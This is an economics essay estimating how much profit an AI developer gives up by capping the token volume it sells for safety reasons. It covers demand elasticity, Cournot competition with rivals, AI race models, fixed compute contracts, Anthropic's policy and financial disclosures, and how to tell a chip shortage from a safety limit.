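Some of the alternatives are older or smaller models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that AI prices span four orders of magnitude. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash offered comparable or better quality for $0.10. Customers who pay $40 for Fable's output presumably need something the cheapest models can't do. But cheaper models keep improving, so the ceiling could fall while a limit is in force.

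In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin study a leading developer that competes with sellers of a simpler model priced at its serving cost, as open-source models might be. Customers with the least valuable uses buy only the simpler model. Customers whose uses fall in between buy just enough tokens from the leader that they don't want any from its rivals. Customers with the most valuable uses buy as much from the leader as they would if it had no rivals.

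This partly supports the claim about valuable uses, since cheap models do not take the leader's best customers. But those customers could still buy the simpler model, which limits what the leader can charge them.

#### Human labour

People can also do many of the tasks AI does. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, AI output is indistinguishable from a worker's, so both sell at the same price. Demand for the output has a constant elasticity of 3, a value economists often use for similar but distinct goods. The AI costs half the original wage to run, and a profit-maximising firm at first adds about 32% to that cost, so it charges about 66% of the original wage. If the firm stopped selling, the price would return to the original wage, so cutting volume can raise the price to at most about 1.5 times what the firm first charged.

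Lehr and Restrepo do not consider a volume limit, but their equations imply that a firm that halves its sales keeps 83% of its profit, and one that cuts them by 90% keeps 27%. With a constant elasticity of 3 and no workers, the firm would keep 89% and 45%. The workers reduce the share of profit the firm keeps well before the price reaches the ceiling, because their output limits how far the price rises.

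In the model, workers leave the affected occupation at 4% a year, and in the long run the AI firm becomes the only supplier and charges 50% more than its cost. The firm would then lose a smaller share of its profit under a limit, if customers had nobody else to hire. In practice, some people would probably return to the occupation once its pay rose.

### When elasticity is one or less

The formula for R works only if ε is above 1. When ε is exactly 1, price is inversely proportional to quantity, so revenue is the same at every volume, as an example in the University of Toronto's *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium* shows. Selling less then reduces serving costs without reducing revenue.

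Suppose customers in the Fable example spent $400 million a month whatever the price. Selling 10 trillion tokens at $40 per million tokens would cost $60 million to serve and leave a profit of $340 million. Selling one trillion at $400 would leave $394 million, and selling a billion at $400,000 would leave almost the whole $400 million. The developer could always increase its profit by selling less, so no volume would maximise it.

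The problem is worse when elasticity is below 1, because revenue then rises as sales fall. Saylor Academy's economics textbook concludes that the best quantity would be "essentially zero", and at most one molecule of the product. The University of Oxford's notes describe a seller that raises its price without limit and earns infinite revenue from an infinitely small amount, a result the notes say clearly makes no sense.

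f and R are undefined without a profit-maximising volume. With an ε of 0.8, for example, the formula would give the impossible result that a developer keeps 105% of its highest profit after halving its sales.

A study could still correctly measure an elasticity below 1. It might have measured the whole market, where elasticity is normally lower than for a single developer, or a developer that charges less than the most profitable price in order to grow, as on the lower half of a straight demand line. Neither result means elasticity stays below 1 as the price rises, so the figure is not a sound basis for predicting the effect of a deep cut. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts that demand for AI use will have an elasticity above 1, because lower prices will make enough new uses worthwhile to raise total spending.

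If there is a maximum price that customers will pay, a most profitable price exists even when demand is inelastic. Suppose ε is 0.8 at every price up to $60 and nobody will pay more. The developer should then charge $60. A developer that charges $40 could cut its sales by 28% and earn more, because the cut would raise its price to $60. But a developer that already charges $60 cannot raise its price without losing every customer, so R equals f and a 10% cut costs 10% of the profit. The profit curve has a sharp corner at its peak, so even small cuts reduce profit in proportion to their size.

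### Prices that nobody has charged

Away from such a corner, a developer can plan a small cut without knowing the shape of its demand curve, because a 10% cut reduces profit by about 1% or less on every curve in the table. To plan a 90% cut, the developer has to know how much its keenest customers would pay. Its sales records provide little evidence of this because they cover only the prices it has charged, and a 90% cut with an ε of 2 requires a price more than three times as high.

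Economists face the same problem when they estimate the effect of a policy nobody has tried. Kang and Vasserman discuss a study of a California programme that gave poorer households a 20% discount on gas and electricity. The researchers measured how households responded near the prices they paid, then extended the demand curve in a straight line to a price nobody had charged. Kang and Vasserman suggest instead choosing a range for elasticity and working out every result it allows.

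The same approach shows that a developer may know little about how much profit it would keep after a deep cut. Suppose ε is 2 at the current price and somewhere between 2 and 4 at every higher price. To sell a tenth of the original volume, the developer would have to charge between 1.8 and 3.2 times the old price, and it would keep between 26% and 53% of its profit. The 26% figure assumes that elasticity jumps to 4 as soon as the price rises. Neither profit figure accounts for a possible price ceiling.

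Kang and Vasserman (2025), in *Robustness Measures for Welfare Analysis*, ask how far the true demand curve would have to differ from the assumed one to overturn a conclusion. The claim that a developer loses at most a quarter of its profit by halving sales is robust, since it is true of every convex demand curve. The claim that a developer can cut its sales by 90% and keep half its profit is much less robust. With an ε of 2, any price ceiling below three times the old price would overturn it, and a developer that has only charged $40 has no sales at $120 to show whether such a ceiling exists.

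## Why the loss grows when rivals replace the withheld service

A single seller loses little profit from a moderate cut in volume because the price rises. When the developer in the Fable example halves its sales, the higher price recovers half of the profit it loses on the tokens it no longer sells. If a rival supplies those tokens, the price rises less and the developer recovers less. A developer that is alone in limiting its volume could therefore lose much more than the single-seller formulas predict.

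### A developer with no influence on the price

At the extreme, the developer is one of many that sell equivalent models, and its own volume makes no difference to the market price. Suppose that price is $40 per million tokens, serving costs $6, and the developer has enough computing for 10 trillion tokens a month. Every million tokens earns $34 until the computing runs out, so the developer sells all it can and makes $340 million. If it sells half as much, the price stays at $40 and it makes $170 million. Retained profit equals retained volume:

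R = f

A 10% cut now costs 10% of profit instead of 1%.

R = f holds only if the cost per token is constant and the price is fixed. If each extra token cost steadily more to serve, the last tokens sold would earn almost no profit, and the result would be R = f(2 − f), as it is for a single seller with a straight demand line. A price of $40 would also be hard to sustain when serving costs $6, because new sellers would enter and push it down. R = f is best treated as a limiting case, in which rivals can replace everything the developer withholds at the current price.

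### Two developers that respond to each other

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described a case between one seller and very many in 1838, and textbooks still use it. Two sellers offer identical products. Each chooses how much to sell, and the price depends on the total. Let the price be P = 1 − Q, where Q is the two developers' combined volume, and let serving cost nothing. (A constant serving cost, the same for both, would leave the percentages below unchanged.)

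If the rival sells q₂, the first developer's profit is q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest when

q₁ = (1 − q₂) / 2

The rival follows the same rule. Both are satisfied when each sells 1/3. The price is then also 1/3, and each developer earns 1/9.

Now the first developer publicly commits to selling only f/3. By the same rule, the rival's best volume rises to (1 − f/3)/2. The price becomes (3 − f)/6, and the first developer earns f(3 − f)/18. Dividing by its normal profit of 1/9 leaves

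R = f(3 − f) / 2

A developer that cuts its sales by 10% loses 5.5% of its profit, and one that cuts them by 50% loses 37.5%. The rival replaces half of whatever the developer withholds, and the rival's profit rises by 56% when the developer halves its sales.

In the Fable example, a rival might sell another 10 trillion tokens a month at the same $40 price. If the developer then cuts its sales to five trillion, the rival expands to 12.5 trillion and the price rises to only $48.50, so the developer makes $212.5 million. It would make $255 million if it were the only seller and could charge $57, and $170 million if its cut had no effect on the price.

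When rivals replace the withheld service, the developer's usual volume is no longer at the flat top of the profit curve. R here compares profit with what the developer normally earns in this market, but the developer could earn more by making a commitment. If it could convince the rival that it would sell 50% more than usual, the rival would sell less and the developer's profit would rise by 12.5%. A commitment to sell less moves the developer down the slope, so even a small cut reduces profit roughly in proportion to its size.

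With n identical developers, of which one limits its sales and the others respond, the formula becomes

R = f(n + 1 − f) / n

which gives the single seller's f(2 − f) when n is 1 and approaches f as n grows.

| Developers in the market | Share of withheld tokens that rivals replace | Profit given up after a 10% cut | After a 50% cut | After a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 25% | 81% |
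| 2 | 50% | 5.5% | 37.5% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 67% | 7% | 42% | 87% |
| 5 | 80% | 8.2% | 45% | 88% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Rivals increase the loss most, proportionally, when the cut is small. Going from one seller to very many raises the loss from a 10% cut tenfold, from 1% to 10% of profit. It raises the loss from a 90% cut only from 81% to 90%, because a single seller facing a straight demand line already loses most of its profit with a cut that large. Rivals therefore most weaken the claim that a developer can trim its volume while losing almost no profit.

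This assumes that the rival can expand. If it had no spare computing capacity and stayed at 10 trillion tokens, the price in the Fable example would rise to $57, and the developer would lose 25% of its profit, as a single seller would.

#### What happens to the risk

Replacement by rivals also weakens the safety case for the limit. If one of two equal developers halves its sales, it removes a quarter of the market's volume. If the rival then replaces half of that volume, total usage falls by 12.5%.

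Whether risk falls by as much depends on whose tokens are more dangerous. If the rival's tokens were twice as risky, the added risk from its new sales would cancel the whole reduction. With five developers, the rivals' tokens would need to be only 25% riskier. But if the danger comes from something only the limited model can do, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, customers who switch to a weaker model add little risk by doing so. The developer still loses the profit, but most of the reduction in risk remains.

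### When every developer cuts

If both developers in the two-firm example cut their sales to the same fraction f, neither replaces what the other withholds. Each sells f/3, the price is 1 − 2f/3, and

R = f(3 − 2f)

A joint cut of 25% raises each developer's profit by 12.5%, and a joint cut of 50% leaves it unchanged. Two competing sellers normally sell more than the volume that would maximise their combined profit, because each ignores how its extra sales lower the other's price. A joint cut moves their total volume towards what a single seller would choose, and a cut of 25% matches it exactly.

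More competition makes a joint limit even more attractive to sellers. By the same algebra, five identical developers could each cut sales by 80% and earn as much as before, but only if customers accepted margins five times as large and had nobody else to buy from.

In the two-firm example, a joint 25% cut raises the price by half and reduces consumer surplus by 44%. Customers lose three and a half times as much as the sellers gain. They might accept that loss if the limit prevented a serious harm, but they would have good reason to ask whether it did, because the sellers would want the same limit even if the AI were perfectly safe.

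An agreement between competitors to sell less also raises a problem under competition law, because that is what a cartel does. American courts have not been receptive to safety as an excuse. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society argued, low bids led to dangerous work. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes joint standards on safety or the pace of research, which US authorities can judge case by case, from agreements on prices or output. A shared cap on tokens sold would be an agreement on output.

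In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI, but Gan notes that the companies' regular meetings to set standards may still raise antitrust concerns.

A limit set by law would not require the developers to agree with each other. It would still raise prices, but the government could collect the sellers' gain for the public by selling permits for the capped volume.

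A joint limit requires someone to check how much each developer sells, because a developer can gain by cheating. If both developers promise a 25% cut and one secretly breaks the promise, the cheat earns 12.5% more than it would by complying, while the other earns 16% less than it did before the agreement. A single seller outside the agreement can also turn the gain from a joint limit into a loss. If two of three equal developers cut their sales to a fraction f of the previous level and the third responds freely, the two that cut keep f(2 − f) of their profit. Halving their sales therefore costs them 25% of their profit, the same share that a single seller would lose.

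### What models of AI races find

Sellers in Cournot's model consider only this month's sales. Economists who write about AI safety have mostly modelled how early to release a system or how fast to develop one, rather than how much of it to sell.

#### Releasing too early or too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers over two periods. Each can release its AI in the first period or spend that period testing it. An unsafe model causes a catastrophe when released, and its developer pays part of the damage and withdraws it. Testing may not reveal the fault. If both developers are active, they split the market, but a developer that released a safe model in the first period keeps a share k, more than half, if the other enters in the second. The risks of the two models can be correlated because developers build them in similar ways.

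In an invented example, each model has a 12% chance of being unsafe, the risks have a correlation of 0.5, and a catastrophe would cost the developer nine times the profit a single seller makes in one period. Testing is perfect, and both periods count equally. With k at 80%, the paper's formulas give the following expected profits, in units of that one-period profit.

| | The rival waits | The rival releases early |
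|---|---|---|
| The developer waits | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| The developer releases early | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The two developers would both do better if both waited. But each earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does, so they both release early and earn 0.37 each. A developer that waited alone would give up 40% of that.

The outcome changes with the size of the first-mover advantage. If the early developer kept only 60% of the market, both would wait without any agreement. At 70%, each would wait if it expected the other to wait, and otherwise release early. Choi and colleagues call this second outcome a race driven by the fear of missing out. In that situation, a believable promise from its rival might be enough for a developer to wait.

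Competition can also make developers release too slowly. When testing is unreliable and two developers' models share most of their risks, each developer can learn whether its own model is safe by watching the other's release. Each has a reason to let the other go first, even when both would earn more by releasing early. A developer that holds back may recover some of its loss by learning from a rival's mistakes.

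The model leaves out price competition and differences between products. A developer in it can only release or wait, not sell half as much, so the 40% loss does not estimate the loss from a volume limit. The model does show that the contrast between acting alone and acting together does not depend on Cournot's assumptions about prices.

#### Speed against safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When more firms compete, each puts a larger share into speed.

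When enough firms compete, they keep racing even if reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm in this model credibly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the Cournot example, the rival expands instead. The likely reason for the difference is that a firm in a race has less need to hurry when its competitor slows, whereas a firm in a market can sell to the customers its competitor leaves unserved. A developer that limits both its research and its sales could face both reactions at once.

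Bueno de Mesquita also suggests that firms may call for industry-wide rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. In a market like Cournot's, firms could have a less admirable motive, since a common limit raises prices.

Gan compares restraint by one lab with a rule for all three labs, each of which chooses how much of its computing to spend on making AI more capable. In the main illustrative scenario, each lab spends 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its share to almost nothing, the other two reduce their shares only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three make the same cut, it falls to 6%. The lone lab achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule would.

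Even the modest slowdown by rivals isn't guaranteed. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize for leading is large compared with what a lab is worth without it, and speed up if the prize is small. The model also leaves out revenue from customers. Labs use the same chips for research and for serving customers, so a lab that does less research has more capacity to sell. Gan's result supports the claim that acting alone achieves less safety, but it can't be used to estimate how much profit a developer loses by selling less.

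### Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone

Anthropic has made a version of this argument official policy. Until February 2026, its rules for managing catastrophic risk committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on several developers. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

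*Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes the same point about the industry in general. Each company controls only its own pace, so one that paused alone might fall years behind its rivals without making anyone safer.

Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. One is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when all the competitors that have one, or soon will, can show that they have contained the risk, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Given the economics above, these are roughly the situations in which a developer gives up little profit by holding back, since it either has the market to itself or has rivals that are also holding back. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" but does not commit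 to it.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real but object to some of the conclusions Anthropic drew from it. They argue that a pause would have credibly signalled that the risks were serious, and might have prompted the missing collective action. If only common rules can solve the problem, they argue, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. It could also have made more unconditional promises that required little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

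Some people lost trust in Anthropic over the change because the old commitment had seemed firmer than it was. That commitment let the company relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they came to think it was better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not follow.

Anthropic's history weakens the argument somewhat. In 2025 it introduced stricter protections, including filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, without waiting for its competitors. Anthropic (2026) describes the cost as reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one, so rivals sometimes follow a developer that goes first. But the filters block a narrow range of requests and probably remove few sales,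 so their low cost is weak evidence of what a developer would lose by halving the volume of a whole service.

Anthropic's argument is also about pausing, which is the most expensive limit. A developer that sells nothing has an R of zero whatever its rivals do. In the two-firm example, a developer that cuts its sales by a quarter keeps 84% of its profit and could still pay for safety research. The argument is therefore much stronger against a full stop than against a partial limit.

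### Models that are not interchangeable

Customers often care which developer they buy from, although Cournot's model assumes they don't, because AI models are good at different things and switching takes work. Choi and colleagues point out that AI agents learn a user's preferences and habits, and that a user who moves to another provider loses what the agent has learned. Companies may also have to rebuild the software they have connected to a model.

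A standard way to include such differences is to let each price depend more on a developer's own volume than on its rival's. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses this form of demand for companies that build products on the same AI model. Applied to two developers with zero serving cost, it becomes

P₁ = 1 − q₁ − γq₂

where γ measures how well one product substitutes for the other, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. Repeating the earlier steps gives

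R = f(2 − f) − (γ²/2) × f(1 − f)

The first term is the single-seller formula, and the second is the extra loss from the rival. Because γ is squared, the extra loss shrinks quickly as the products become less alike. With γ at 0.5, the rival replaces a quarter of the withheld tokens. Halving sales then costs 28% of profit, much closer to the single seller's 25% than to the 37.5% for identical products, and a 10% cut costs 2.1%. With γ at 0.8, halving sales costs 33%.

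Compared with the Cournot example, differences between models reduce both what a developer loses by limiting volume alone and what developers gain from a joint limit. With γ at 0.5, the most profitable joint cut is about 17% and raises profits by 4%, while a joint cut of 50% lowers each developer's profit by 12.5%.

The loss also depends on how the rival competes. Cournot's rival chooses a volume and lets the price adjust, but AI developers publish prices. When the limited developer raises its price, a rival with a different AI model gains customers and can raise its own price a little, which sends some of them back. In the textbook model of price competition, again with γ at 0.5, halving sales costs the developer 21% of its profit, less than a single seller would lose. Cutting sales by 10% even raises its profit by 0.3%.

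The two versions probably apply over different periods. For a few months, a rival's computing capacity is roughly what it has already bought, and it can change its price more easily. Over a year or two, it can build enough capacity to serve the customers the developer turned away, so Cournot's version fits better. A short-term limit could therefore cost a developer with a distinctive model about as much as it would cost a single seller, if the customers who leave come back afterwards.

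## How fixed computing costs and scarce capacity change the loss

The formulas so far assume that a developer buys computing by the token. When the developer in the Fable example sells a million fewer tokens, it saves the $6 it would have spent on serving them. In practice, developers book much of their computing years ahead. If customers buy less and the booked chips sit idle, the developer loses the revenue and still pays for the chips, so a volume limit costs more than the formulas imply. If computing is scarce, the developer can use the chips for something else, and the limit may cost very little.

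### What the freed computing is worth

These two arguments differ only in what they assume the freed computing is worth. Let w be what the developer earns or saves with the computing that one withheld unit would have used. If the chips stand idle, w is zero. If the developer can stop paying for them, w equals the serving cost, c, as in the earlier formulas. If another use pays well, w can be higher than c. Extending the textbook result for a single seller and a straight demand line gives

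R = f(2 − f) − (1 − f)(c − w) / (P* − c)

where P* is the price before the cut. The computing counts as a cost here even when the developer can no longer avoid it. In the Fable example, P* is $40 and c is $6 per million tokens.

| What happens to the freed computing | w | Profit change after a 10% cut | After a 50% cut | After a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stands idle | $0 | −2.8% | −34% | −97% |
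| The developer stops paying for it | $6 | −1% | −25% | −81% |
| It earns or saves twice its cost | $12 | +0.8% | −16% | −65% |

Idle chips nearly triple the profit lost from a small cut in volume, because every million tokens withheld, including the first, wastes $6 of computing. The effect would be much larger for a service with a thinner margin. If serving costs were half the price, halving sales would cost the developer 75% of its profit with idle chips, compared with 25% without them.

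The last row shows a small gain because a developer whose computing is worth $12 elsewhere should sell about 9% less even without a safety limit. This could be the case if the developer rents the last chips it needs at short notice for twice the usual price. Under a volume limit, it could then drop the most expensive chips first.

### Contracts that run whether or not customers buy

Anthropic's contracts show how much computing a developer may have to pay for regardless of sales. Mint's *Explained* reports that the company must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 and pay the difference if it uses less. It can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a similar contract with Google had grown to about $121.3 billion by early November. In an earlier draft of the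 prospectus, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, citing Reuters, reports that about 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

The total had risen to $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases by the filing of 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Almost all of it is for computing and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year. The company could owe more than the listed total. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that the total given a week earlier left out $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals without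 a fixed dollar amount.

A short limit may waste less computing than these figures suggest. Amazon's minimum covers spending over ten years, so unless the contract also sets yearly minimums, Anthropic could use less this year and more later. The SpaceXAI contract costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can end it on 90 days' notice once its initial periods finish in January and March 2027. Anthropic could then save most of a year's payments during a year-long limit, but would save almost nothing during a month-long one.

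A long limit raises a different problem, because Anthropic signed these contracts expecting much higher sales. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts Anthropic's 2028 revenue target at $190 billion to $200 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. If a limit halved the 2028 revenue, the remaining $95 billion to $100 billion would not cover those five deals, although cancelling SpaceXAI's would cut their cost by more than a third.

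### How fixed costs magnify a fall in operating profit

Anthropic also pays for research, salaries and much else that a volume limit does not reduce. These costs don't change how many dollars the limit loses, but they make the same dollars a much larger share of operating profit. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had $17 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If revenue had been 15% lower and no cost had fallen with it, the whole adjusted profit would have disappeared. (The figures Anthropic first gave investors, which PYMNTS reported, were $16.8 billion and 11%, so an 11% fall would have been enough.)

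The adjusted figure leaves out stock-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. With those included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, and any net loss from a limit would have added to it.

Some costs do fall with revenue, such as the share that cloud companies keep when they sell Claude. According to Mint, sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026. If all three keep about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales, the share estimated for Amazon and Google in 2025, Anthropic saves roughly 8 cents for every dollar of revenue it loses. Revenue would then have to fall by about 16% to eliminate the adjusted profit.

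How much a developer would have to cut its volume to lower its revenue by 16% depends on how its price responds. A single seller with a straight demand line and Anthropic's 85% margin would have to cut volume by about a third, because its price would rise as it sold less. If rivals kept the price where it was, a 16% cut in volume would be enough.

The loss also depends more on how the price responds than on whether the chips stand idle. If Anthropic had cut its third-quarter volume by 10% and saved no computing costs, it would have lost $1.7 billion in revenue at an unchanged price, or two thirds of its adjusted profit. With the single seller's price rise, it would have lost $400 million, or 16% of that profit. Saving the serving costs, at 15% of revenue, would have reduced the loss by about $250 million in either case, to more than half of adjusted profit at the unchanged price and 6% with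 the price rise.

Anthropic could survive a few quarters of operating losses. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and Observer reports expected proceeds of $84.6 billion from the share sale and a private placement. But in a passage of the prospectus quoted by Kahn, the company warns that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Its bonds are already rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. A limit on volume could therefore raise its borrowing costs well before it ran short of cash.

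### When scarce computing makes a limit cheap

A safety limit costs nothing if the developer could not have sold more without it. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the Fable developer has chips for only five trillion tokens a month and charges $57 per million. A safety limit of six trillion tokens changes neither its sales nor its profit. A limit of 4.5 trillion costs it $18 million a month if its only gain from the freed computing is the $6 saving.

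A developer that is short of computing usually has other uses for it. At five trillion tokens, selling another million adds $40 to revenue, after allowing for the lower price on all the others. If the developer divides its chips sensibly, the computing needed for that extra million must be worth about $40 in other services or research too, or the developer would already have moved chips from one use to the other. When the limit cuts sales to 4.5 trillion tokens, revenue falls by $20.9 million, but the freed computing is worth about $20 million elsewhere, so the limit costs less than $1 million a month instead of $18 million.

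Each further cut in sales costs the developer more than the last, because the sales it gives up are worth more. Halving sales from five trillion tokens would cost $21 million, or 8% of the profit, if every freed chip still earned the same elsewhere. The loss would be larger if chips earned less as more of them moved to other uses.

#### Two models on the same chips

The argument applies most directly to a developer that restricts one model and keeps selling another. For each model, let v be the price of a million tokens minus any costs other than computing, and let h be the number of chip-hours they require. The model then earns v/h per chip-hour. If a limit on model A frees H chip-hours and the developer uses them for model B, the loss is

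H × (v_A/h_A − v_B/h_B)

The developer pays for the computing either way, so its cost doesn't affect the loss. For each chip-hour the limit frees, the developer loses the difference between what the restricted model would have earned and what the next-best use of the chips earns.

Suppose the restricted model sells at $40 per million tokens and a standard model at $20, and computing is the only cost. The standard model needs one chip-hour per million tokens. The developer withholds five trillion tokens of the restricted model, and both prices stay the same.

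| | Restricted model needs 2 chip-hours | Restricted model needs 1.2 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted model's earnings per chip-hour | $20 | $33.33 |
| Standard model's earnings per chip-hour | $20 | $20 |
| Chip-hours freed | 10 million | 6 million |
| Revenue lost | $200 million | $200 million |
| Revenue gained from the standard model | $200 million | $120 million |
| Net loss | None | $80 million |

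When the restricted model needs twice the computing, its higher price only offsets its greater use of chips, so the developer loses nothing by withholding it. When it needs only 1.2 times as much, the developer loses 40% of the revenue from the withheld sales. A model's price is therefore little help in estimating the cost of restricting it unless its computing needs are also known.

The calculation assumes customers will buy six or ten trillion more standard tokens at $20 per million. Suppose the developer already sells 20 trillion and has to lower the price to $18 to sell another six trillion. Its revenue from the standard model rises by only $68 million, because existing customers also pay less, and the net loss grows from $80 million to $132 million.

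The loss may also be smaller than the prices suggest. A developer that earned $33 per chip-hour on one model and $20 on another would normally move chips to the first until selling more of it brought no extra profit. The gap can persist if only a few customers want the more expensive model, but then the tokens it could still sell would bring in less than $40 per million. If the developer applies the limit by raising the price, it gives up those tokens first.

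#### Research as the next-best use

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic treats its computing as one pool for serving customers, training and research. In the first half of 2026, serving used at most 27% of the pool, and training, research and internal use took at least 66%. If Anthropic had halved its sales and given the freed chips to research, those other uses would have had up to a fifth more computing in total. Its profit for the period would have fallen as much as if the chips had sat idle, because any return from research would come later.

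If the greatest danger comes from faster AI research, moving the freed chips from customers to research might increase the risk that the limit was meant to reduce. According to Rijo, Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". To avoid adding to the risk, a developer would have to limit its research computing as well, and would then lose one of the most valuable uses of the freed chips.

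Delaying training can also free chips to serve customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, at a time when it was struggling to meet demand. If the company could use some of the idle chips this way, the delay may have cost it little that quarter, or even raised profit.

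### Whether capacity limits sales in 2026

The usage limits and outages earlier in 2026 fit Anthropic's account of a shortage, but a company that is selling shares has a reason to say that demand exceeds supply. Its spending on computing is better evidence. Rijo reports that third-quarter costs included $5 billion for computing under short-term commitments, which the company says costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts. PYMNTS puts revenue at $1.70 per dollar spent on computing that quarter, which implies that Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing, about half of it under short-term commitments. A company with spare chips would hardly have paid that premium.

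The premium does not show that customers used the extra chips. Anthropic may have rented them for research, or to free its own chips for research.

Other evidence suggests that the shortage eased during the third quarter. Nolan reports that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. A seller that cannot serve its existing customers normally has little reason to lower its prices. Prices probably fell partly because newer models do the same work with less computing, as Anthropic says of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may also have forced Anthropic to lower its prices. Revenue per dollar of computing fell too, from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.70, which could mean that the supply of chips grew faster than sales or that the new chips cost more.

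Revenue growth slowed in the same quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and its other products is nearing saturation. Thezvi instead blames stronger rival models, customers' dislike of several Claude releases and perhaps a seasonal dip. Either explanation would mean that computing capacity was not the only limit on sales.

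Capacity can also be short at some hours and plentiful at others. Anthropic told investors that its computing base did not fluctuate with demand during the period, but office workers mostly use Claude during the day. Its half-price batch service may help fill the quieter hours. Even if the service was overloaded every afternoon, a limit that removed only night-time usage would free computing that few other customers wanted.

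The shortage of computing capacity may ease in 2027. Tom's Hardware expects SpaceXAI to reach full delivery in December 2026, with more chips from Broadcom and the first from AMD to follow. Anthropic warns that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to pay for it, which would reduce its profit margins. A limit that cost almost nothing during the shortage of early 2026 could then leave expensive chips idle.

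### Telling a shortage from a safety limit

A shortage of chips and a safety limit can look identical to customers, because either can lead a developer to impose quotas, keep a waiting list, raise prices or sell its best model only to selected organisations. A developer might also face both at once. Suppose its chips can serve four trillion tokens a month of a new model and its safety team allows five trillion. The developer can truthfully say that it has a safety limit, but its chips determine how much it sells, so the limit costs it nothing until it has enough chips to serve more than five trillion tokens a month.

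To estimate the lost profit, an outsider would need to know how much the developer would have sold without the safety limit. That depends on how it would have divided its computing capacity, which Anthropic does not disclose. Financial results help little, because a well-run developer uses the freed chips for another model, so its total revenue hardly changes. The developer also has a reason to describe a shortage as a safety measure, since it would rather appear cautious than bad at planning. During a share sale, however, it might prefer to emphasize the shortage, because unmet demand suggests future growth.

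The pattern of limits can still suggest whether the cause is a chip shortage or safety. A developer short of chips should ration the uses that earn the least per chip-hour, whatever their risks. If it refuses customers who would pay more per chip-hour than the ones it serves, safety is a more likely reason, although it might also be protecting a long-standing customer. Either cause could explain a limit on the number of tokens, but a ban on a dangerous use that needs very little computing is hard to explain by a shortage.

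Adding capacity can also help show whether a developer restricted usage because of a chip shortage or for safety. If it doubles its chips and lifts the restrictions within weeks, the shortage was probably the reason. If it keeps the restrictions while chips sit idle, it is giving up profit to do so. The result is harder to interpret if the developer also improved its safeguards over the same period, because that would have given it a good safety reason to lift the restrictions.

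## How a limit today affects later revenue

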